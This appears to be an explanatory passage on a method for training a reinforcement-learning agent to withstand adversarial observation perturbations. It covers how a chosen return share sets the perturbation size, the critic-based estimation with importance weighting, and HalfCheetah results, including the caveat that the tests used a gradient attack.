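The share also determines how cautious the victim becomes. Roughly, the victim takes a safer route when doing so raises its worst-case return by more than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the return it loses in ordinary conditions. If a detour lowers the ordinary return by 10 points, it must raise the worst-case return by more than 15 points at $\lambda=0.6$, but only by about 4.3 points at $\lambda=0.3$.

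The exact condition involves optimal policies, which are unknown for a simulated robot. Schott and colleagues therefore use a slowly updated copy of the victim as a reference. A critic estimates the copy's return for each perturbation size. These estimates identify the largest size that preserves the chosen share of the return. During training, the attacker mostly samples sizes below this limit and occasionally above it, so that the critic gets data from the whole range.

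The problem of outdated data also arises here, because the current victim collects the data but the critic evaluates the slower copy. To correct for this, Schott and colleagues weight each recorded step by how much more or less likely the copy was than the victim to take the same action. They also update the critic throughout training, because otherwise the chosen perturbations can shrink to nothing or jump to the maximum, and the victim may lose the robustness it has gained.

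They tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting from a trained SAC victim and continuing for 30 million steps, with three runs per setting. A share of 0.6 gave the best results. Victims trained at one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly at that size, while training with random sizes gave broader protection. At every attack strength tested, and without an attack, the victim trained with a share of 0.6 had higher returns than those trained with random sizes. The main tests used the same kind of gradient attack as the training, one that follows a critic trained on undisturbed observations, so they are weak evidence of how this victim would fare against a learned attacker that plans ahead.
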